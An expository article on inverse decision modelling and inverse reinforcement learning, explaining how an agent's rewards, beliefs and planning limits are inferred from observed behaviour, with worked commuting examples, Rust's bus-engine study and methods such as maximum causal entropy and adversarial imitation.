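# Inverse decision modelling and whether a fitted model accounts for an agent's behaviour

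## Inferring goals and planning from observed behaviour

Inverse decision modelling uses an agent's behaviour to infer the preferences, beliefs and limits that could have produced it. The agent can be a doctor ordering tests, a driver choosing a road, an animal or a computer program. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar set out the approach in general form in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), but economists, computer scientists and psychologists had already worked on versions of the problem for decades.

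### One road, three drivers

A driver has two roads to work. The short one takes 20 minutes and the long one 25, and on most mornings she takes the long one. Someone who sees only her route cannot tell why. She may like the view of the river, she may wrongly believe that roadworks still block the short road, or she may have learned the long road before the short one existed and never reconsidered.

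Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS devices in the cars of Minneapolis–St Paul residents and compared their routes with the fastest ones available. Only 13.5% of commuting trips matched the fastest route completely, and 21.7% did when up to a tenth of the route was allowed to differ. Drivers lost less than five minutes on almost 90% of all trips, but the GPS data don't show why they took slower routes. Zhu and Levinson mention possible reasons, such as quick stops for coffee, children to drop off and a liking for other features of a road. They also cite earlier research showing that travellers systematically misjudge travel time.

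People watching someone repeat an action also have to work out whether it reflects habit or preference. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed participants a map on which someone took the same route home either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Most participants predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut (94% after two repetitions and 86% after eight). When told that the commuter had kept to the old route and asked why, 43% of participants used words such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot" after two repetitions, and 57% did after eight. But Gershman and colleagues point out that more repetitions could also make an observer more confident that the commuter prefers that route.

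An unplanned disruption can sometimes help distinguish preference from habit. In February 2014 a strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for all or part of two days. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied 6,946 passengers who had made the same trip every working morning before the strike. By the end of the following week, the share who had changed route was up to 5.4 percentage points higher among passengers whom the strike had forced to change their usual trip than among the rest. A two-day closure should not change the route of someone who already knew the alternatives and preferred the old one, so some of these people had probably been missing a better journey. Passengers who went back to their old route may have done so out of either preference or habit.

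### States, rewards and beliefs

Most of the field describes such choices with a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$ (at the fork, at 7.40) and takes an *action* $a$ (turn left). The *transition probability* $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$. This chance depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ measures how much the agent values taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 now. In this model, the agent aims for a large expected sum of discounted rewards.

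A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists often use the word for taxes and regulations; here it always means the agent's own rule.)

Often the agent can't see the whole state, which is called *partial observability*. The driver at the fork can't see whether a barrier stands two miles down the road. She has a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and her policy can depend on that belief or on everything she has seen and done so far. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), the simulated agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a state proportional to its old probability times the chance of the observation in that state.

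Suppose the driver gives a 40% chance to roadworks, and her phone's map then shows the short road as clear. If the map shows it as clear on 90% of days when the road is open and on 20% of days when there are roadworks, her probability of roadworks should fall to $0.4\times0.2\,/\,(0.4\times0.2+0.6\times0.9)$, or about 13%. Real people may update too little or too much. Jarrett and colleagues allow for this by giving the agent one rule that turns observations into beliefs, possibly in a biased way, and another that turns beliefs into actions.

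A *trajectory* is one sequence of observations and actions, such as clear map, long road, rain, long road. Jarrett and colleagues define *behaviour* as the probability distribution over trajectories produced when the agent acts in its environment. This distribution captures the order of actions as well as how often each occurs. A driver who strictly alternates between two roads and a driver who tosses a coin each morning both take the long road half the time, but only the coin-tosser ever takes it three days in a row. Behaviour also depends on the environment, so the same policy can yield different behaviour in another town.

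### From reward to action

An investigator needs a further assumption to get from what the driver wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the missing piece a *planner*, which "bridges between the reward function and the policy". Their planner takes in a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, bias and error. Jarrett and colleagues use a broader planner that returns behaviour from a set of *planning parameters*, which can include beliefs and mental limits as well as reward. Running a planner from parameters to behaviour is the *forward direction*, and inference goes from behaviour back to parameters.

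The simplest planner always picks the best action. It has an awkward consequence for anyone with data, because a single unexpected turn would refute it. Most applied work therefore uses some version of a *soft-optimal policy*, which favours better actions without always choosing them:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is the *temperature*. As $\alpha$ approaches zero the agent always takes the best action (barring ties); as it grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. The long-run values come from a pair of equations that refer to each other:

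$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is a softened maximum over the values of the actions available there. If we start from any guess for $V$ and apply these equations repeatedly, each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a single solution.

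Suppose reward is measured in minutes and the temperature is 2. The river-lover knows that both roads are open and values the view at 8 minutes, so the long road is worth −25 + 8 = −17 to her and the short road −20. The misinformed driver cares only about time. She thinks there is a 40% chance of roadworks on the short road, which would make the trip take 40 minutes in total, so the short road is worth −28 to her and the long road −25. For both drivers the long road is worth 3 more than the short road, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3/2})$, about 82%, that they take it. The third driver also takes the long road on 82% of mornings, but she does so out of habit, without comparing the two roads.

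| Driver | Value of long road | Value of short road | Chance of long road | Chance after the map shows the short road clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the river | −17 | −20 | 82% | 82% |
| Suspects roadworks | −25 | −28 | 82% | 23% |
| Acts from habit | – | – | 82% | 82% |

Observing more mornings will not distinguish the drivers until the map changes. This is *partial identifiability*, in which several parameter values generate the same behaviour, so the data cannot be used to determine which is correct. The clear map identifies the misinformed driver, whose short road now takes her an expected 22.6 minutes, but it does not distinguish the river-lover from the creature of habit.

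In a longer problem, the value at the fork affects earlier choices. For the river-lover, $V$ at the fork is about −16.6. If she must first decide whether to drive or work from home, the value of driving includes that −16.6, discounted.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the policy above from a *Boltzmann-rational* one, which applies the same exponential formula to ordinary optimal values. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily now but values each option as if all its later choices would be perfect. Under the soft equations, the value of each option also accounts for noise in later choices. Skalse and Abate illustrate why an agent might plan this way with a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. An agent prone to mistakes has reason to take the direct train,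 even though a perfect agent would take the faster route.

### Entropy, likelihood and divergence

*Entropy*, $H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures how unpredictable a choice is. With natural logarithms, a choice that always goes one way has entropy 0, an even split between two roads has 0.693, and the 82–18 split has 0.475. The river-lover's fork has a value of −16.6, higher than the −17 of her better road, because the softened maximum adds the temperature times the entropy, 0.95, to her average over the two roads, −17.55.

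Machine learning researchers usually read that bonus as an extra reward the agent gets for keeping its choices varied. Economists instead assume that the driver always picks her best option, but that her reasons on any given morning include things the analyst can't see, such as her mood or an errand. If these hidden influences follow a type 1 extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve), independently for each option, her choices take exactly the soft-optimal form. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the economists' reading to work from the 1970s and 1980s and show that both readings yield the same formulas. So a temperature of 2 might measure the driver's carelessness or the analyst's ignorance, and the analyst can't tell which from her choices alone.

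The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the data. Suppose the driver takes the long road on eight mornings out of ten. A model with an 82% chance of the long road gives that exact sequence a probability of $0.82^8\times0.18^2$, about 0.0066. The river-lover, misinformed-driver and creature-of-habit models all give it this same probability. A coin-toss model gives it $0.5^{10}$, about 0.00098, so each of the other three has nearly seven times the likelihood. In general, the analyst multiplies $\pi(a\mid s)$ over all the recorded choices, along with the transition probabilities where those also need estimating, and searches for the parameters that maximise the product.

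*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $M$: $D(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$. It is zero when the two are identical. The divergence from the 82–18 driver to a coin-toss model is 0.22, but swapping the two gives 0.26, so it is not strictly a distance. When $P$ is the observed behaviour and $M$ the model's, the parameters with the highest likelihood also have the lowest divergence. Jarrett and colleagues also use the divergence inside the planner to measure how much effort an agent puts into departing from a default, as when a doctor departs from standard guidelines.

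### Copying, wanting and deciding

With these tools an investigator can attempt three different jobs, and people often run them together.

*Imitation* copies an agent's actions. With enough data on a driver's morning commute, a program can learn that she takes the long road 82% of the time, without assuming that she wants anything. That may be enough to reproduce her commute on the same roads.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes a planner, commonly an optimal or soft-optimal one, and infers the reward that would lead it to take the observed actions. Suppose a driver takes a longer road along a river because he wrongly believes the short road is closed. If the model assumes he knows the short road is open, it will explain his choice by a preference for rivers.

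*Inverse decision modelling* describes how the agent decides. The investigator chooses which parameters, including the reward, to fix and which to infer. In Jarrett and colleagues' example, an investigator specifies what a clinician ought to aim for, then asks how consistently the clinician pursues it, or whether the clinician's beliefs look optimistic or pessimistic compared with neutral ones. Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning are special cases that use particular choices of planner and of what to infer.

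Evans and colleagues show that the choice of planner can reverse the inferred preference. Their simulated agent moves around a grid and chooses among places to eat. In one test, it walks to a vegetarian café by the longer route. It may prefer the longer walk, it may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that the shop was closed, or it may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt it on the shorter route. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain the walk in their own words, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that scored highest in the model. In another test, the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model that doesn't allow for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. The model that did allow for it put a 59% probability on a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are only slightly above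 half, and agreement with human judges doesn't prove what an agent wants.

### Why three fields want an answer

Researchers in econometrics, machine learning and cognitive science took up this problem separately. Rawat and Rust date the economists' version, *dynamic discrete choice*, to the 1980s. Economists mainly use it to predict the effects of untried government policies. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

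Machine-learning researchers took up inverse reinforcement learning after a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Many of them wanted to train machines for tasks where nobody can write down the reward, such as driving well. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, Google researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

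Cognitive scientists use the term *inverse planning* in their work on understanding minds, including how people understand one another. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes the method as simulating how a roughly rational agent perceives, plans and acts, then using Bayes' rule to infer which beliefs and desires probably led to an action.

These purposes require different standards. Skalse and Abate observe that when the aim is imitation, the inferred reward needn't match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps the machine perform well. An economist forecasting the response to a new tax needs a model that stays accurate after the tax takes effect. A psychologist who concludes that the driver loves rivers is wrong if the driver is only misinformed, even if the model accurately predicts what she does each morning.

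Jarrett and colleagues call their fitted model a "complete (generative) account" of the behaviour, but they caution that it is an "as-if" interpretation, not a claim about the processes in a clinician's head. This leaves open when a fitted model accounts for behaviour. A model of the driver might generate whole weeks of commuting that look like hers, but it might be so flexible that it would have fitted anybody. A rival model with quite different parameters might fit equally well, as with the river and the roadworks. The model might also fail when a new bridge opens.

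## Methods for inferring rewards, beliefs and biases

To infer what an agent wants or believes, an investigator assumes a model of how the agent plans and searches for the parameters that make the model's behaviour resemble the agent's. Methods differ in how good a planner they assume the agent is and in how they measure the resemblance.

### A fit worked by hand

An agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B and picks A 80% of the time. Assume that its choices are soft-optimal, and let $w$ be the value of A minus the value of B, divided by the temperature. The probability of A is then

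$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

The investigator looks for the $w$ that maximises the average log-likelihood of a choice, $0.8\log p+0.2\log(1-p)$. The gradient (the slope as $w$ changes) is $0.8-p$, the observed share of A minus the model's share. At $w=0$, $p$ is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.3 and $w$ should rise. If each step adds the whole gradient, $w$ moves to 0.3, then 0.53, then 0.70. After ten steps, $w$ is 1.21 and $p$ is 0.77. The gradient reaches zero when $p=0.8$, at $w=\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4$, or about 1.39.

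This number is the ratio of the value gap to the temperature. A gap of 1.39 at temperature 1 fits exactly as well as a gap of 2.77 at temperature 2, so researchers usually fix the temperature in advance. The fit is perfect, but for any other share between 0 and 100%, some value of $w$ would have fitted just as well.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

The first inverse reinforcement learning methods made a stricter assumption. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent always takes a best action, and they described the whole set of rewards that would make its policy optimal. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the value of state $s$ to an agent that follows policy $\pi$. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when

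$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

In every state, the action the agent takes must lead to a future at least as good as any other action would.

Suppose a driver always turns towards the river at a fork and never towards the ring road, and both roads end at the same office. The inequality then requires only that the river route be worth at least as much as the ring road. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 100 and 0. Rewards of zero everywhere also satisfy it, because no option is then better than the one she takes.

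Ng and Russell therefore also aimed to make the observed policy beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. They capped the size of the rewards, because otherwise the margin could grow without limit. If rewards must lie between −1 and +1, the margin is widest when the river gets +1 and the ring road gets −1. The driver's choices determine only which road gets the higher reward, since the size of the gap comes from the cap.

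Two of the three algorithms also require the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in states where nobody has observed it. The method also handles mixed behaviour poorly. If a driver takes the long road on 82% of mornings and the short road on the rest, and both choices are always optimal, the two roads must have equal value. The inferred reward then does not reflect the 82–18 split.

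Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an imitator trained with their method would perform close to the expert even if it never recovered the expert's reward. They described each situation by *features*, such as minutes on the road and whether the river is in view, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them. An imitator whose average features equal the driver's then earns the same average reward, whatever her true weights are. For example, the 82% driver averages 24.1 minutes and 0.82 river views, so anyone else with those averages does equally well by her standards, whether she cares about the minutes or the river.

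### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can share the same average features. Suppose a driver has three roads, of 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and her average trip takes 23. She might take the 20-minute road on 70% of mornings and the 30-minute road on the other 30%, or she might use all three. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages, because it adds the least structure beyond what the data require. Their 2010 version, *maximum causal entropy*, solves

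$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through the solution. They attach a penalty weight to each feature, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which rises or falls until the averages match. The best policy for any given weights turns out to be soft-optimal at temperature 1, with a reward equal to the weighted sum of features. So the multipliers that began as a device for enforcing a constraint end up as the inferred reward.

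For the driver with three roads, each extra five minutes multiplies a road's probability by the same factor. An average of 23 minutes requires a factor of 0.527, which gives the roads probabilities of 55%, 29% and 15%. The weight on each minute is $\log(0.527)/5$, or −0.128. The method would assign the same weight and probabilities to a driver who used the 70–30 split, even though she never takes the 25-minute road. It matches the features the investigator chose, but the rest of the behaviour can differ.

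In longer problems, a computer repeats three steps. It solves the soft-optimal equations for the current weights, calculates the average features of the resulting policy, and updates the weights by subtracting those averages from the observed ones and adding a multiple of the difference. This difference is the gradient of the log-likelihood, as Rawat and Rust point out in their August 2026 survey. The $0.8-0.5$ in the fit by hand is this difference for a single feature, which is 1 for option A and 0 for option B.

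Causal entropy counts only the unpredictability of the agent's choices, given what the agent knew when it made them. This corrects a flaw in the 2008 version, which counted the randomness of the whole trajectory, including randomness that came from the world. That version favours a road with erratic traffic over an equally good one with steady traffic, because more can happen on the erratic road.

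*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum entropy principle to mean-field games, in which each member of a very large population responds to the behaviour of the population as a whole.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists had already been fitting sequential decisions by maximum likelihood. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine, whose running costs rose with its mileage, or pay to replace it, which reset the mileage to zero. Engineers had long worked out the best replacement rule from known costs. Rust instead inferred the costs from Zurcher's decisions, which he called the "inverse" problem.

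If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000. Rust assumed that Zurcher always chose optimally, using information missing from the records, such as a driver's report that the engine ran smoothly or a workshop with no free bay. Rust could instead have added random error to the model's predictions, but that would have meant assuming that Zurcher planned optimally and then departed from the optimum at random.

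The model assumes that the hidden influences are independent from month to month once mileage is known. Rust admitted that this assumption was strong. A hidden fault that lasted half a year would violate it.

Rust first estimated how quickly the buses gained mileage, which doesn't depend on Zurcher's preferences. He then estimated the costs with a *nested fixed point algorithm*, which runs one loop inside another. For each trial set of costs, the inner loop solved Zurcher's decision problem over 90 mileage bands, including the future savings from installing a new engine now. The outer loop compared the resulting choice probabilities with his recorded choices and adjusted the costs to raise the likelihood. On an IBM PC, each trial took about four minutes with all of the roughly 16,000 monthly records. Rust based his cost estimates on about half of those records, from 104 buses.

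Rust fitted the model twice, once with a discount factor of 0.9999, which makes Zurcher care about next month almost as much as this one, and once with a discount factor of 0, which makes him ignore the future. The data are about 600 times as probable under the forward-looking model. If the estimates are converted to dollars using the average replacement cost of \$8,062, another 5,000 miles on the engine adds about \$2.17 to the monthly cost of running a bus in the forward-looking model and about \$78 in the short-sighted one. A short-sighted Zurcher would replace an engine only if this month's costs were already large, so the short-sighted model needs much higher costs to fit the same replacements.

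*Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication, resolved discrepancies in how researchers had processed the bus data. The estimates changed modestly, and the tests of short-sightedness gave essentially the same results. The shape of the cost curve is less certain. Rust tried several shapes, including linear and square-root curves, and his statistical test couldn't reject any of them. He chose between them based partly on simplicity and his knowledge of buses.

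Later economists tried to avoid solving the decision problem again for every trial reward. A 1993 method by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller estimates choice probabilities directly from the data and uses them to calculate long-run values. It is faster but less precise, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the estimated reward. Rawat and Rust report that a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray removes the inner loop and runs up to a thousand times faster.

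### Why the two models agree

Zurcher's choice probabilities have the same form as those of Ziebart's agent, even though Zurcher always picks his best option and the agent randomises. This holds if Zurcher values each action $a$ at $Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where the analyst can't see $\varepsilon(a)$, and each $\varepsilon(a)$ independently follows a type 1 extreme value distribution with scale $\sigma$. Apart from a shift common to all actions, the probability that $\varepsilon(a)$ falls below $x$ is then $\exp(-e^{-x/\sigma})$.

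The agent picks $a$ if every rival $b$ has a hidden influence below $\varepsilon(a)+Q(a)-Q(b)$. Let $u=e^{-\varepsilon(a)/\sigma}$. The chance that rival $b$ falls short is then $\exp\big(-u\,e^{(Q(b)-Q(a))/\sigma}\big)$, and $u$ itself has density $e^{-u}$. Multiplying over the rivals and averaging over $u$ gives

$$\pi(a)=\int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-u\sum_b e^{(Q(b)-Q(a))/\sigma}\Big)\,du=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\sigma}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\sigma}}$$

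Economists call this the *logit* formula. An agent without hidden influences also follows it if the agent maximises its average value plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of its choices, $\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)+\alpha H(\pi)$. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't increase this sum, so $Q(a)-\alpha\log\pi(a)$ must be the same for every action. Therefore $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, which is the logit formula with $\alpha$ in place of $\sigma$.

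The long-run values must also agree, since $Q$ includes future value. If the hidden influences average zero, the expected value of the best option is $\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\sigma}$. This is the softened maximum from the soft-optimal equations, so both agents have the same values at earlier decisions and the same policy everywhere.

For the driver who likes the river, a temperature of 2 corresponds to hidden influences with a standard deviation of about 2.6 minutes on each road. On mornings when she takes the short road, the hidden influence in its favour averages 3.4 minutes. On mornings when she takes the long road, the hidden influence in favour of that road averages 0.4 minutes. The average of these two figures, weighted by how often she takes each road, is 0.95 minutes, which equals the entropy bonus in the other reading.

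The agreement depends on the extreme value distribution. Normally distributed influences give no such formula, and Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists adopted the extreme value form largely because it makes the calculations manageable.

### Distributions over rewards

Each method so far returns a single reward. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for each possible reward. The investigator starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. In larger problems a computer draws random samples from the posterior, because it can't list every reward.

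The width of the posterior shows how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data. In the two-option example, suppose the investigator starts with a flat prior on $w$ and sees A eight times in ten choices. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.1 to 3.5. After 80 A's in 100 choices, it runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. More data won't distinguish two explanations that give every observation the same probability, as with the river and the suspected roadworks. Their posterior odds stay the same as their prior odds.

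Ramachandran and Amir also assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent, which plans as if it will make no mistakes later. Suppose four routes are equally good, but one branches off at the first fork while the other three share their first stretch. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each direction equally often because both are equally good, so it takes the lone route on half its trips and each of the others on a sixth. A soft-optimal agent takes each route on a quarter of its trips. The two assumptions can therefore lead to different inferred rewards from the same trips.

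Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in fairly simple environments, while maximum-entropy methods had scaled to much larger ones. Like Bayesian methods, Ng and Russell's older maximum-margin method relied on a prior, but did so without stating it. According to Rawat and Rust, its answer is the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards that are zero in most states.

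### Matching distributions of behaviour

The simplest way to imitate an agent is *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, but its small errors accumulate. A cloned driver with a 1% chance of a wrong turn at each junction has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 junctions without a mistake. A wrong turn can also lead to streets that the original driver never visited, where the clone has no data.

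*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes both imitation and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to match distributions of behaviour. A common target is the *occupancy measure*, the discounted number of times an agent is expected to take each action in each state. Matching it is more demanding than matching a few average features, because the match must hold for every state–action pair.

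Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's 2016 method, *generative adversarial imitation learning*, matches occupancy by training two programs against each other. A classifier estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert rather than the imitator, and the imitator earns reward for pairs that the classifier rates as likely to be the expert's. Suppose the expert takes the long road on 82% of mornings and the imitator on 50%. The best classifier gives a long-road trip a $0.82/(0.82+0.50)$, or 62%, chance of being the expert's, and a short-road trip a 26% chance. The imitator therefore shifts towards the long road until both figures are 50% and the classifier can only guess.

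The method produces a policy. The classifier's score can serve as a reward during training, but the score depends on how the training environment works. A 2018 variant by Justin Fu and colleagues separates a reward from a term that absorbs the value of future states (a use of potential shaping). They tested both methods on a simulated four-legged robot with two legs disabled. The robot trained with the older method failed completely, while the one trained with the separate reward learned to crawl.

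A model can closely match an agent's occupancy and still get the order of events wrong. If the state doesn't record yesterday's route, a driver who strictly alternates between two roads has nearly the same occupancy as one who chooses between them by tossing a coin.

Newer methods also try to avoid modelling the environment. Rawat and Rust describe several that work from recorded transitions and use neural networks to approximate long-run values, including a 2025 estimator called GLADIUS. To obtain a unique reward, GLADIUS still needs an anchor, an action whose reward the investigator already knows in every state, because any policy can be rationalised by some reward. These "model-free" methods also depend on an implicit assumption that the agent's expectations match what happens. If the driver wrongly believes that the short road is closed, the reward inferred from her route will be wrong.

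### Mistaken beliefs

An investigator who knows the reward can infer the belief instead. Suppose the driver cares only about time, the temperature is 2, and roadworks would add 20 minutes to the 20-minute road. If she thinks roadworks have probability $q$, the long road is worth $20q-5$ more to her than the short one. She takes the long road 82% of the time, which implies a gap of 3, so $q$ is 0.4. Economists have used the same approach to infer what professional tennis players, who plainly want to win the game, believe about where to serve.

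Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer an agent's beliefs about how actions change the world, represented as a set of transition probabilities. They assume that the agent is soft-optimal given those beliefs, and they observe it performing tasks with known rewards. Their algorithm searches for the beliefs and long-run values that make the recorded actions most likely, and penalises values that violate the soft-optimal equations.

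An agent's apparent mistakes in pursuing a known goal provide information about what it believes its actions will do. If someone steering a spacecraft towards a landing pad keeps turning too late, the delay suggests that he expects it to respond faster than it does. One task isn't enough, because any behaviour on it would fit a belief that every action leads straight to the target, although that belief would fail to explain the behaviour when the target moves. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals and assumed that the agent's beliefs stayed the same across them. They also tried limiting the inferred beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce.

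In simulations, maximum causal entropy accurately learned unknown rewards from misguided behaviour when it used the inferred beliefs, but not when it assumed that the agent understood the world correctly.

### Temptation and inconsistent discounting

A person can also know the facts and still abandon a plan. The usual discount factor can't produce this, because it keeps the relative value of two rewards a day apart the same however far away they are. Evans and colleagues used *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k=1$ per day, \$100 today beats \$110 tomorrow, which counts for only \$55. From a month away, the agent prefers the \$110, because \$100 in 30 days counts for \$3.23 and \$110 in 31 days for \$3.44. When the 30th day comes, it switches and takes the \$100.

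The extra parameters are $k$ and the agent's type. A *naive* agent plans as if its current ranking will not change, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees the change. The investigator infers both parameters together with the agent's preferences, initial beliefs and the noise in its choices.

An agent's route helps distinguish its preferences from bias or noise. In one example, an agent takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes close to a doughnut shop and goes in. An agent that simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to an identical shop nearer the start, and one that simply preferred the café would have kept walking. The model infers that the agent is either naive or very noisy. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the doughnuts, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when it passed close to them.

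The data may not constrain some parameters. If the agent already knows that a noodle shop is closed, how much it likes noodles does not affect where it walks. The conclusions also depend on how much random error the investigator allows. The model gives a 59% probability that the doughnut-eater really preferred the café, and this probability rises when the prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

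### Limited computation

Some agents know what they want and what the world is like but can't work out the best plan. The temperature is a poor measure of this limit because the noise it describes depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard the option is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is just as long and takes more searching to discover. A model based on values and noise can't explain this switch, because the values of the two stars haven't changed.

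Their extra parameter is a *budget*, the number of planning steps the agent runs before it acts. In the maze, it is the number of moves the agent looks ahead. The investigator infers one reward shared by all the agents and a separate distribution of budgets for each agent or group, choosing those that maximise the probability of the recorded actions averaged over possible budgets. The computation is manageable when each planning step builds on the one before, because a single run of 20 steps also shows what the agent would have done after 1, 2 or 10.

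Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in mazes with five exits. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves in states held back from the fit, compared with 20% for a model with an inferred temperature. The inferred temperatures did not differ significantly between agents that looked one move ahead and agents that looked 20 moves ahead. The maze test favoured the method because the researchers had generated the behaviour from their own model, but they also applied the method to people describing colours and playing chess.

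An agent can make a mistake because it holds a false belief, gives in to temptation or stops searching too soon, and each method allows for only some of these causes. Jarrett and colleagues combine biased beliefs and several kinds of limited effort in one planner, which they pair with an inverse planner. But Rawat and Rust found relatively little work by 2026 on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on telling whether their mistakes come from poor planning or false beliefs.

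Inferring rewards is harder when the agent is still learning, because its behaviour changes even when its goals don't. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who watches such an agent from the start. In one version of the problem, the agent's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and in another, its policy approaches a Boltzmann-rational one. They prove guarantees for some inference algorithms in these settings, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

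## Fitting a decision model as a projection

Jarrett and colleagues treat all of these methods as versions of one operation, which they call a projection. It takes observed behaviour and returns a fitted behaviour that the assumed planner can generate. In geometry, a projection sends each point to a chosen surface and leaves points already on the surface unchanged. Whether a fitting procedure likewise leaves behaviour unchanged when the planner can already generate it depends on how the procedure measures closeness.

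### Five definitions

Definition 1 covers *behaviour*, written $\phi$, the distribution over trajectories that the agent and its real environment produce together.

Definition 2 covers the *planner*, $F$. It takes a setting $\psi$, which lists the possible states, observations, beliefs and actions, along with planning parameters $\theta$, and returns a behaviour:

$$F:\Psi\times\Theta\to\Phi$$

The projection requires the planner to return exactly one behaviour for each $\theta$. A planner that always picks the best action fails this requirement when a driver values two roads equally, because any mixture of the roads is then optimal. A soft-optimal planner meets it in this case by choosing each road with probability one half.

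Definition 3 divides the parameters in two. The investigator fixes the *normative parameters* $\theta_{\text{norm}}$ in advance and infers the *descriptive parameters* $\theta_{\text{desc}}$ from the behaviour. The *inverse planner*, $G$, does the inferring:

$$G:\Phi\times\Theta_{\text{norm}}\to\Theta_{\text{desc}}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine both what an agent wants and how it plans, so investigators have to fix part of the model, but they can choose which part. To find out how consistently a doctor pursues a given goal, they fix the reward instead of inferring it, as most earlier researchers did.

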